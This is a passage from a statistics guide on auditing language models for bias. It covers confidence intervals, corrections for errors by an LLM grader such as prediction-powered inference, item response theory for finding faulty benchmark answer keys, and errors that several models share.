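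Having few items or clusters causes a milder version of the same problem. A bootstrap of six stories underestimates the standard error by about 9%, and the percentile method also omits the larger multiplier that small samples need. Together, these errors make the interval for a simple average about 30% too narrow with six stories and about 9% with 20. Jack and colleagues had about 20 base prompts, so their intervals are probably slightly too narrow, though not by enough to affect their conclusion.

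Running more resamples makes the calculation of the interval more precise but does not solve this problem. With 1,000 resamples, each limit typically varies by about 8% of a standard error if the auditor runs the bootstrap again. With 10,000, it varies by about 3%. For agreement in the invented audit, the variation falls from 0.11 to 0.04 points, while the interval remains 5 points wide. Halving that width would take about 800 disputes. Resampling needs no new answers from the model, so 10,000 resamples is a sensible default.

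### Alternatives to the bootstrap

Several consistency metrics don't need resampling at all.

| Metric | Suitable interval for a wider population of items |
|---|---|
| Share of items answered identically | Wilson or Clopper-Pearson |
| Pairwise agreement, entropy | Standard error of the item scores, or the bootstrap |
| Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha | Bootstrap over items, preferably BCa |
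| Conditional rates | Bootstrap over items, recomputing both counts |
| Flip rate, for new wordings as well as new items | Pigeonhole bootstrap, counting only different wordings |
| Range across wordings | Shuffling to test for an effect; bootstrap over items if the range is large |

When 161 of 200 disputes are answered identically, the Wilson interval is 74.5% to 85.4%. If the items are clustered, the first two rows need the clustered methods described earlier.

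With few items or nearly perfect consistency, a Bayesian model like the one for clustered items is often better for the other metrics. Each item takes the place of a story, and the items' probabilities of a biased answer follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. The expected agreement is 1 − 2*ab*/((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)), and kappa is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Software converts the plausible values of *a* and *b* into an interval for either metric. The interval has some width even if every item is unanimous, because the model allows for disagreement that the audit did not observe. That width depends on the prior, so the auditor should show the result under more than one prior.

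Claims limited to the items in the test need a different method, because redrawing items would add irrelevant uncertainty and redrawing repeats would create duplicates. The auditor can collect ten answers to each item and divide them into five separate pairs. Each pair either agrees or disagrees, and the five results are independent. Their variance divided by five estimates the sampling variance of that item's agreement rate. The standard error of the average agreement rate is the square root of the sum of these estimates over all items, divided by the number of items.

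## Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

So far, every verdict in the invented audit has been treated as correct. Suppose instead that a language model graded the 200 answers and made some mistakes. It flags 90% of biased answers (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of unbiased ones (its specificity). Of the 24 flagged answers, about 15 would typically be biased and nine would be false alarms. The observed rate of 12% would then correspond to a true rate of about 8.2%.

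False alarms inflate the observed rate most when bias is rare, because nearly all the answers are unbiased. In 1,000 answers with a true rate of 1%, this grader flags nine of the ten biased answers and about 50 of the 990 unbiased ones. The observed rate is nearly 6%, and about 85% of the flags are wrong.

### Deriving the correction

Let *f* be the share of answers the grader flags, *p* the true bias rate, and Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity. The flags consist of correctly flagged biased answers and false alarms:

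*f* = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + *p*(Se + Sp − 1)

Solving for *p* gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*p* = (*f* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

For an observed rate of 12%, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.85 = 8.2%. An observed rate of 5% implies a true rate of zero, because false alarms alone would produce it. If the observed rate is below 5%, the formula gives a negative number, which the auditor should report as zero.

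The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags biased and unbiased answers equally often. The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 97% instead of 95%, an observed rate of 5% would imply a true rate of 2.3%.

### An interval that includes the grader's uncertainty

An auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the grader have judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that accounts for this extra uncertainty. With *n* machine-graded answers, and a calibration set of *m*₁ biased and *m*₀ unbiased answers, the standard error is approximately

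√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁)/(Se + Sp − 1)

The terms under the root come from the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Dividing by *J* magnifies all of them when the grader is poor. The published interval improves coverage in small samples by adding nearly two flagged and nearly two unflagged answers to the machine-graded set, adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, and shifting the centre slightly.

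Suppose the grader flagged 90 of 100 biased calibration answers and cleared 95 of 100 unbiased ones. The corrected interval for the invented audit is then 0.4% to 15.3%, whereas the Wilson interval, which ignores grading errors, is 8.2% to 17.2%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 machine-graded and 200 calibration answers, the corrected interval had close to 95% coverage at every true rate, while the uncorrected interval had almost no coverage at most rates.

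More machine-graded answers reduce only the first term. With the same calibration set, the standard error is 3.6 points for 200 machine-graded answers, 2.5 points for 2,000 and 2.4 points for any number above about 20,000. Reducing it further requires more human labels.

The mix of labels also matters. Specificity causes most of the uncertainty here, so unbiased calibration answers are more useful than biased ones. For an accurate grader, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of

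*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*f* − 1)√((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

For the invented audit, this means 168 unbiased and 32 biased answers, which lowers the floor from 2.4 to 1.9 points. The rule requires answers whose true status the auditor already knows, perhaps from an earlier audit, because in a new audit the auditor knows only which answers the grader flagged.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures the grader's average error on a random sample and subtracts it. Consider a larger invented audit of 2,200 disputes, with one answer to each:

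1. The grader scores every answer, 1 for biased and 0 for unbiased.
2. The auditor draws 200 answers at random, and people label them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. The auditor averages the grader's scores on the other 2,000 answers. It flagged 240, or 12%. (Averaging over all 2,200 is also valid and slightly more precise.)
4. The auditor calculates the grader's mean error on the 200 labelled answers. People found 16 biased answers, of which the grader flagged 14. It also flagged nine unbiased answers, so its mean error is (9 − 2)/200 = 3.5 points.
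5. The corrected rate is 12% − 3.5% = 8.5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance. If *m* is the number of human labels, *e* the share of answers the grader gets wrong and *d* its mean error,

Var = *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (*e* − *d*²)/*m*

Here *e* is 11/200 = 5.5%, so the standard error is √(0.1056/2,000 + 0.0538/200), or 1.8 points. The number of human labels again limits how small the standard error can get, because the second term does not depend on *n*.

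The method works however biased the grader is, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under study. If people label only the answers that look suspicious, the grader's errors on those answers may differ from its errors on the rest. The auditor should also tune the grader's prompt on answers outside the labelled sample. Otherwise the grader will do better on the labelled sample than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

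A tuned version gives the grader a weight λ:

*p̂* = human average + λ(grader's average on unlabelled answers − grader's average on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The λ that minimises the estimate's variance is the covariance between human and grader scores divided by (1 + *m*/*n*) times the variance of the grader's scores. In the example it is 0.54.

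| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | 12.0% | 0.7 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 8.0% | 1.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 8.6% | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.5% | 1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 8.3% | 1.4 points |

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the grader is perfect. They also compared the methods on users' votes between answers from Claude Opus 4 and another model, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. With GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the grader, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned method and 76 to 96 points for the sensitivity and specificity correction.

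The older correction is still useful when the labels come from outside the audit. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the share of biased answers differs between the calibration set and the audit, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. However, the grader's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets.

### Choosing which answers to label

An auditor can do better than a simple random sample by labelling flagged answers at a higher rate than unflagged ones. Sensitivity and specificity calculated directly from such a sample would be wrong, because missed biased answers would be underrepresented. Instead, the auditor estimates the share of flagged answers that are biased, *a*, and the share of unflagged answers that are biased, *b*, and combines them:

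*p* = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

Chen and colleagues show that an estimate built from these two shares is as precise as the tuned method when labelling is random. The formula also works when the two groups have different labelling rates, provided the labelling is random within each. The variance is lowest when the numbers of labels in the flagged and unflagged groups are in the ratio

*f*√(*a*(1 − *a*)) : (1 − *f*)√(*b*(1 − *b*))

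If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and flags 12% of answers, about 62% of the flagged answers and 0.9% of the unflagged answers are biased. The best way to divide 200 labels is then 82 flagged and 118 unflagged answers, which reduces the standard error from 1.4 to 1.1 percentage points.

People labeling 118 unflagged answers would find only about one biased answer on average, and might find none. If they found none, the upper limit on the bias rate among unflagged answers would still be 2.5%, which could add 2.2 points to the overall rate. An auditor who labels only flagged answers cannot estimate this contribution.

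### How many human labels a grader is worth

The benefit of a grader depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. Arawjo recommends estimating the effective number of human labels with

*m*/(1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

where *N* is the total number of answers. In the invented audit of 2,200 disputes, ρ² is 0.49 and the 200 labels are worth about 363. In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 answers, the grader multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.5 when ρ² was 0.4, and by about 2.3 when it was 0.6. At 0.2 the gain could be as little as 6%. Arawjo therefore suggests a minimum ρ² of 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of labels, and they reduce to the usual ones if the grader is uninformative.

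A poor grader or too few unlabelled examples can make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with a weak prediction model, the original method needed 40 labels to detect an effect in deforestation data, compared with 35 for human labels alone. In a protein study with only 1,000 unlabelled examples, the method needed 869 labels, compared with 652.

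Tuning should prevent this in large samples by reducing λ, but the auditor must estimate λ from the same scarce labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated how closely the grader's scores must correlate with human scores for the tuned method to do better than human labels alone. For normally distributed scores and unlimited machine grading, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*m* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels. A common safeguard is to estimate λ on one half of the labels and apply it to the other, which raises the threshold to 0.35. If the grader's scores are unrelated to the human ones, the estimate from this version has 11% more variance than one from the 20 human labels alone.

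The intervals can also be too narrow. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that the simple tuned method had only 87% coverage with 20 labels, lower than the coverage of the interval from human labels alone. Arawjo's software reduces this problem by pulling λ toward a value based on how often the grader appears useful in resamples of the labels, and by adding the uncertainty in λ to the interval. It requires at least 15 human labels per condition and recommends 30. Those numbers seem low for a bias audit, because at a true rate of 8.2%, there is an 8% chance that 30 random labels include no biased answer.

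Perfect agreement in a small sample is also misleading, because the software would treat the grader as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false alarm and one imaginary miss per condition, and disclosing that they were added.

Current graders are often too inaccurate to help much. Lee and colleagues tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.6, on human preferences between chatbot answers. For all seven, the sensitivity and specificity correction was less precise than human labels alone, even with unlimited machine grading. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain from the tuned method on preference data, because the grader's choices correlated weakly with people's. Graders can probably judge whether an answer sides with the asker more easily than which of two answers is better. On an easier preference test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough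 for the correction to help.

When the bias rate is low, a grader must be more accurate for Lee and colleagues' correction to beat human labels. By the formula they derive, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 94% on both at a true rate of 8.2%, but only about 85% at a rate of 50%.

### A grader that favours one version

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both versions of a matched pair, its errors shrink the expected gap to *J* times its true size. Errors can create an expected gap where no true gap exists only if sensitivity or specificity differs between the versions. In the earlier invented comparison, the model sided with men in 24% of disputes and with women in 20%. Grader errors alone could produce this gap. Suppose the true rate was 17.6% for both, and the grader caught 90% of biased answers in both versions. If it wrongly flagged 10% of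 unbiased answers to men but only 5% of those to women, the observed rates would be about 24% and 20%.

A grader can agree closely with people overall and still create false differences between groups. Arawjo simulated graders with various biases and counted how often uncorrected tests showed a difference that did not exist. For yes/no scores, the false positive rate fell as kappa rose, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most likely at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, probably because a precise grader adds little random noise, so even a slight bias toward one group becomes statistically significant. Correcting the tests with prediction-powered inference kept the false positive rate near 5% when the items people labelled were chosen at random.

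Arawjo also demonstrated the problem with real essays on four topics. The average score from six graders had a kappa of 0.66 with human scores, and an uncorrected test found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Arawjo then ran the corrected test 300 times, each time with a new random choice of 30 labelled essays per topic, and it found a difference in 5% of the runs.

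Using one calibration set for two groups can increase the error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions, with Gemma 4 31B as one of the graders. The grader's *J* was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's.

| Method | Estimated difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
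| Uncorrected | −11.5 points | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared calibration set | −21.8 points | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibration sets | +13.7 points | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The shared correction nearly doubled the uncorrected estimate, moving it in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each group and reporting the difference with its interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing calibration data, but one that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions the interval included zero, yet the shared correction produced a significant difference between two models with nearly identical accuracy.

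For matched pairs, the auditor can test the grader without human labels by having it grade each answer twice, with only the asker's gender changed in the text. The verdict should not change, so McNemar's test on the pairs whose verdicts differ can show whether the grader favours one gender. If gender is irrelevant to the verdict, it is better to remove it from the text before grading.

Swapping labels can't detect a grader that reacts to other differences between the answers, such as length. Arawjo constructed an example in which a new prompt improved a model's answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but made them shorter, and the grader rewarded length. The uncorrected estimate of the improvement was −0.08 points. Correcting it with human labels on 15 items per condition gave 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

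To correct the gap between versions, the auditor draws pairs at random and has people label both answers in each. The correction is the average human gap minus the average grader gap in those pairs. A confidence interval for the correction also tests whether the grader favours one version, but a narrow interval needs many labels. If the grader's errors in the invented comparison were unrelated between versions, 100 labelled pairs would give the correction a standard error of about 4 points, as large as the gap between versions.

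### When human labellers disagree

Each of these corrections adjusts the grader's results to match human labels, including any mistakes the labellers make. If labellers wrongly call 2% of unbiased answers biased, the corrected rate will be almost 2 percentage points too high when bias is rare. Labellers should therefore work independently and, where possible, without knowing which version of a dispute they are judging.

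Before labelling begins, the auditor needs to decide what a disagreement between labellers means. If the scoring rule gives each answer a correct label and people sometimes misread the rule, several labellers can judge each answer, and a majority vote or an expert can settle disagreements. Lee and colleagues assume that a predefined procedure of this kind exists.

If reasonable people disagree about what counts as siding with the asker, a majority vote hides that disagreement. The auditor can instead estimate the average share of people who would call an answer biased, so that an answer two of three labellers call biased scores 0.67. Prediction-powered inference works with fractional scores, but the sensitivity and specificity correction does not, because it requires every answer to be either biased or unbiased.

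One randomly chosen labeller per answer is enough for an unbiased estimate of this average. As with repeated answers from a model, labelling more answers usually improves precision more than getting more opinions on each. Some answers should still have two or more labellers so that the auditor can report how often people agree. If groups of labellers differ consistently, separate rates for each group are more informative than a single average.

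## Finding the items a model gets wrong every time

A bias rate of 12% could mean that a model errs occasionally on many disputes or every time on a few. The disputes it gets wrong every time need a closer look because the answer key, the record of which answer counts as correct, may be wrong instead of the model. In the invented audit with five repeats, the model gave a biased answer every time on seven of the 200 disputes, which accounted for 35 of the 120 biased answers.

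### How many repeats

If an item has a true probability *p* of a biased answer, *K* independent repeats are all biased with probability *p*ᴷ. When all *K* answers are biased, the lower limit of the exact two-sided 95% interval for *p* is the value at which *p*ᴷ = 0.025, which is 0.025^(1/*K*).

| Repeats, all biased | Lower limit for the item's error chance | Items expected to do this by luck, out of 1,000 with a true chance of 50% |
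|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 125 |
| 5 | 48% | 31 |
| 10 | 69% | 1 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.001 |

Five biased answers out of five are therefore compatible with a 50% chance of error on that item. Ten out of ten put the chance above about 69%, which doesn't establish that the model gets the item wrong every time. To show that the chance is above 90%, the auditor would need 36 biased answers in a row.

These limits apply to an item the auditor chose beforehand. An auditor who searches through many items will find some that the model got wrong ten times out of ten by luck. Among 1,000 items that the model has a 50% chance of getting wrong on each try, about one will reach ten out of ten. Among 1,000 items with a 70% chance, about 28 will.

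Error rates for single items seem fairly stable. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers from Qwen3-8B to each question on six benchmarks and split the answers at random into two blocks. The rank correlation between the questions' success rates in the two blocks was at least 0.85 on every benchmark.

### Identical and varied wrong answers

Suppose a model picks at random each time it answers a question with four options. It will be wrong ten times out of ten with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so about 56 out of 1,000 such questions would look like constant failures. The chance of picking the same wrong option all ten times is only 3 × 0.25¹⁰, or about three in a million. Ten identical wrong answers therefore mean that the model favors that answer, which is much stronger evidence of a systematic error than ten varied wrong answers, which may only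 reflect guessing.

A model can favour an option for its position rather than its content, as Ding's test with shuffled options showed, so the auditor should change the order of the options between repeats. When only two verdicts are possible, wrong answers to an item are always identical, so their agreement can't be used as evidence. The auditor can recover some of this evidence by allowing more verdicts, such as "both are at fault", or by checking whether the model gives the same mistaken reason each time.

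The same mistake can also recur across items. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, had GPT-5.4 mini write short programs to detect the recurring mistakes of five small, older models. One task was to summarise dialogues without revealing private data. For each model, the three most active programs caught between 32% and 76% of the faulty summaries, mostly by detecting phrases that attach a name to an action. Programs written for one model caught 83% of that model's faulty summaries and 68% of other models'. In molecule generation, the figures were 57% and 14%, so those mistakes were mostly particular to each model.

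### Selected items look better when rerun

An item can reach the top of a list of failures because its true error rate is high, because of bad luck, or both. The luck does not carry over to a new run. In the extreme case where all 200 disputes have a 12% chance of a biased answer, about 22 of them would get at least two biased answers out of five. Their average observed rate would be 43%, and on a rerun it would fall to about 12%. If the auditor had changed the prompt before the rerun, the drop would look like an effect of that change.

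The simplest remedy is to split the repeats. With ten answers per item, the auditor uses five to choose the worst items and the other five to estimate their error rate. Luck in the first five doesn't affect the other five, so the estimate is unbiased for the chosen items. The auditor can then swap the halves and average the two results. The drawback is that five answers identify the worst items less reliably than ten.

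The alternative is to use all the answers and pull each item's rate toward the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage. One way to do this is the beta-binomial model, the same model as for consistency metrics, in which the items' error chances follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. An item with *x* biased answers out of *K* then has an estimated error chance of

(*x* + *a*)/(*K* + *a* + *b*)

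The sum *a* + *b* equals 1/κ − 1, where κ is the intraclass correlation of repeated answers. Multiplying that sum by the overall rate gives *a*. In the invented audit, κ is 0.57, so *a* + *b* is about 0.76 and *a* is about 0.09.

| Biased answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 2% | 19% | 36% | 54% | 71% | 88% |

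If the auditor reran the seven disputes where all five answers were biased, about 88% of the new answers would be biased, and only about four of the seven disputes would again have five biased answers. For the 16 disputes with at least four biased answers, the bias rate would fall from the observed 89% to about 79% on a rerun.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how much the items differ. If κ were 0.1 instead of 0.57, five biased answers out of five would shrink to 43%, because chance would be a more likely explanation than an unusual item. Shrinkage assumes that the items are not a mixture of kinds with very different rates, and its estimates can be misleading if they are. Splitting the repeats doesn't require this assumption, so it is safer for a published figure, while shrinkage is more useful for ranking items.

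### Item response theory

Results from many models can show whether an item behaves like the rest of the test. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a* (unrelated to the *a* and *b* of the beta distribution). The two-parameter version, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, is

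P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination controls how steeply the chance rises with ability.

| Invented item | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*b* = −1, *a* = 2) | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Hard (*b* = 1, *a* = 2) | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| Poor discrimination (*b* = 0, *a* = 0.5) | 38% | 50% | 62% |
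| Reversed (*b* = 0, *a* = −2) | 88% | 50% | 12% |

Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable. The formula depends on ability and difficulty only through the difference between them, so analysts usually fix the scale by giving the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

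The theory assumes that a single ability explains performance on all items, and that a model's results on different items are independent once its ability is known. It also treats models as separate test takers, although many share training data. In a bias audit, "correct" means unbiased, so θ measures resistance to the bias. That resistance may not rise with general capability, so the auditor should estimate θ from the bias items.

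### Items that strong models fail more often

Weak models get hard items wrong more often than strong models do. If strong models miss an item more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. The strong models may be answering correctly, while the weak models match the key by guessing or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use correlations to find such items. If a test measures a single ability, models with more of that ability are more likely to get each item right, so results on any two items should be positively correlated across models. An expert then reviews any item with low or negative correlations. Truong, Tu and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models add little information. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue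 (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, extend the approach to tests that mix different types of score.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add two parameters to the formula, a floor *c* for lucky guesses and a ceiling *d* for the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model:

P(correct) = *c* + (*d* − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

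They first estimate the models' abilities from well-behaved items, then fit two curves to each item. As ability grows, the chance of matching the answer key rises toward 100% if *d* = 1 and falls from *c* toward zero if *d* = 0. They flag the item if the falling curve fits the results better.

Neither method can flag an item that every model fails, because the scores on it don't vary and so can't correlate with ability. Land and Bikel set aside 27 such items, which all their generative models got wrong according to the answer key, and inspected them by hand in case the key was wrong.

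BSDProbe, the method that Hu and colleagues developed, needs only six models because it uses 20 repeats of each item. The steps are:

1. Rank the models by their accuracy on the whole benchmark.
2. For each item, count the correct answers from each model.
3. Find the best-fitting success rates that never fall from one model to the next stronger one.
4. Measure how much worse this restricted fit is than one without the restriction.
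5. Flag the item if chance alone would produce so large a gap at most 5% of the time, according to simulations.

One item that BSDProbe flagged comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 AM until 11 PM, and the question is how many he staples. Six models, ordered from weakest to strongest, had 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 of their 20 answers marked correct. The best fit in which the success rate never falls as models get stronger gives all six the same rate, 23%, which describes those counts very poorly. The three strongest models answered 1,800 every time. They were right, because the interval is 15 hours, but the key is 360, as if Vince had stopped at 11 AM. The key can therefore be wrong even when three models give the same rejected answer 60 times.

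### How often audits find faults

Truong and colleagues flagged the 50 most suspicious items on each of nine benchmarks, and expert reviewers confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. On GSM8K, the review found 16 invalid questions that an earlier audit had missed. Truong and colleagues say the earlier audit found about 5% of questions invalid, but the labels they used mark 88 of 997, or 9%. Correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

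Faulty scoring can be much more common than faulty questions. Truong and colleagues found problems with about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, nearly all caused by the automatic scoring. For example, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

Land and Bikel tested 114 models on seven benchmarks, four of which ask which of several responses is better. They flagged 874 of 19,164 items. GPT-5.4 weighed arguments from models on both sides and judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. By these figures, 6% to 7% of all the items were faulty, and a little over half of the faulty items had been flagged. Flagging was most accurate at the top of the list, where 95% of the first 200 items had a wrong key (leaving out subjective items).

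The share of flagged items ranged from under 1% on multiple-choice versions of two maths benchmarks to 32% on one part of RM-Bench. In that part, the answer key ranks a short correct response above a detailed one with an error inserted, and the models may have favoured the detail. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but a bias shared by strong models, such as favouring detailed answers, could affect both the flags and the verdicts on them.

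BSDProbe flags far more items, as the table shows for three sets of models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 8% | 4% | 7% |

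Hu and colleagues note that a flag can come from a model's specialisation or from the scoring as well as from a faulty item, so these are not fault rates. With 20 repeats, the test detects almost any real difference in what two models know, including cases where the weaker model happens to know more about one question. The ranking of models is also unreliable on hard benchmarks. On GPQA, the two smallest Qwen3 models scored 29.0% and 29.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so their order means little. Fewer repeats make the flags less stable. With five instead of 20, the decision to flag stayed the same for 94% of GSM8K items but only 65% of GPQA items.

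Strong models can also fail together when the answer key is right. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, which includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly. On these six items, weak models guessed almost at random while strong ones converged on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel point out that results alone cannot distinguish this pattern from a wrong key, so a person still has to read the item.

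### Testing the key in a bias audit

The seven disputes that always got a biased answer make up only 3.5% of the invented audit, so a fault rate as low as those above could account for all of them. If the asker was actually right in those seven, the model judged them correctly, and the bias rate on the other 193 disputes is 8.8%.

The auditor can test this without relying on the key by giving the model the same dispute with the other party asking. The model will switch to the other party if it favours askers, and back the same person as before if its answer simply differs from the key. Backing the same person is evidence against a bias toward askers, but the key may still be right, because the model may have misread the evidence.

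*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same logic to find errors without labels. It shows models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It missed the rest because the models also rejected the true claim, so there was no contradiction to detect.

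When the model keeps ruling for the same person in a dispute, the auditor needs people to judge the evidence without seeing the answer key or the model's verdict. If they agree with the model, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the dispute has no clear answer and cannot count as an error in either direction. The reviewers should also check a random sample of disputes the model seemed to get right, because removing faulty items only from the model's errors would make the bias rate too low.

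### Errors shared between models

Language models often make the same mistakes, so several models failing an item in the same way is not enough to show that they share a bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even if they had different developers.

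*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

The agreement expected from random choice is too low a baseline for judging whether two models are related. Some wrong options attract nearly every model, and when the answer key marks a correct option as wrong, all the models that answer correctly are counted as making the same error. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the baseline for each pair from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. They also separate the chance that both models are wrong,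 given that at least one is, from the chance that they give the same answer when both are wrong. A hard test raises the first probability even if the models are not similar.

With this correction, they compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, using five repeats per question. Pairs of models shared fewer wrong answers when their replies to unrelated prompts were structured more differently, as measured by how poorly the texts compressed together. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 (interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. So some shared error seems to come from similarities between particular models, not only from the questions.

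Using a checker from a different developer helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues show that both accept a false claim with probability

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If two models each get 20% of items wrong, they both get the same item wrong 9.8% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% of the time when it is 0.26. If the less similar model, with the lower correlation, has an error rate of 25%, the rate of shared errors rises back to 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. Among 15 open-weight models, pairing across model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal activity, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way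 of reading the activity, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Shared errors are thus weak evidence about cause, because a wrong key, an ambiguous question, a tempting wrong option and shared training data can all produce them. An error that only one model makes is easier to interpret, because the other models' agreement with the key suggests that the item is sound, unless they learned the key from published data. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

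## Testing which item characteristics predict the bias

After an auditor removes disputes with faulty answer keys, the remaining errors may still share a characteristic, such as being mostly in long disputes or in disputes about money. A regression can test this by relating the verdict on each item to the item's characteristics. If the pattern is real, the developer knows which cases to fix and may be able to predict how the model will treat new disputes. But the invented audit's 24 biased answers are enough to test only one or two characteristics, so the auditor has to choose them carefully.

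### Choosing and measuring the characteristics

| Characteristic | One way to measure it in a set of disputes |
|---|---|
| Topic | Two people independently assign each dispute to one of a few categories |
| Length | Number of words, usually on a logarithmic scale |
| Familiarity | How often the key terms occur in a large collection of text |
| Language | Language of the prompt, after a native speaker has checked the translation |
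| Position of the correct option | Whether the question names the person in the right first or second |
| Rated difficulty | Average rating from several people who follow a written scale |
| Strength of the misleading cue | 0 if the asker only describes events, 1 if the asker claims to be right, 2 if the asker also cites supposed evidence |

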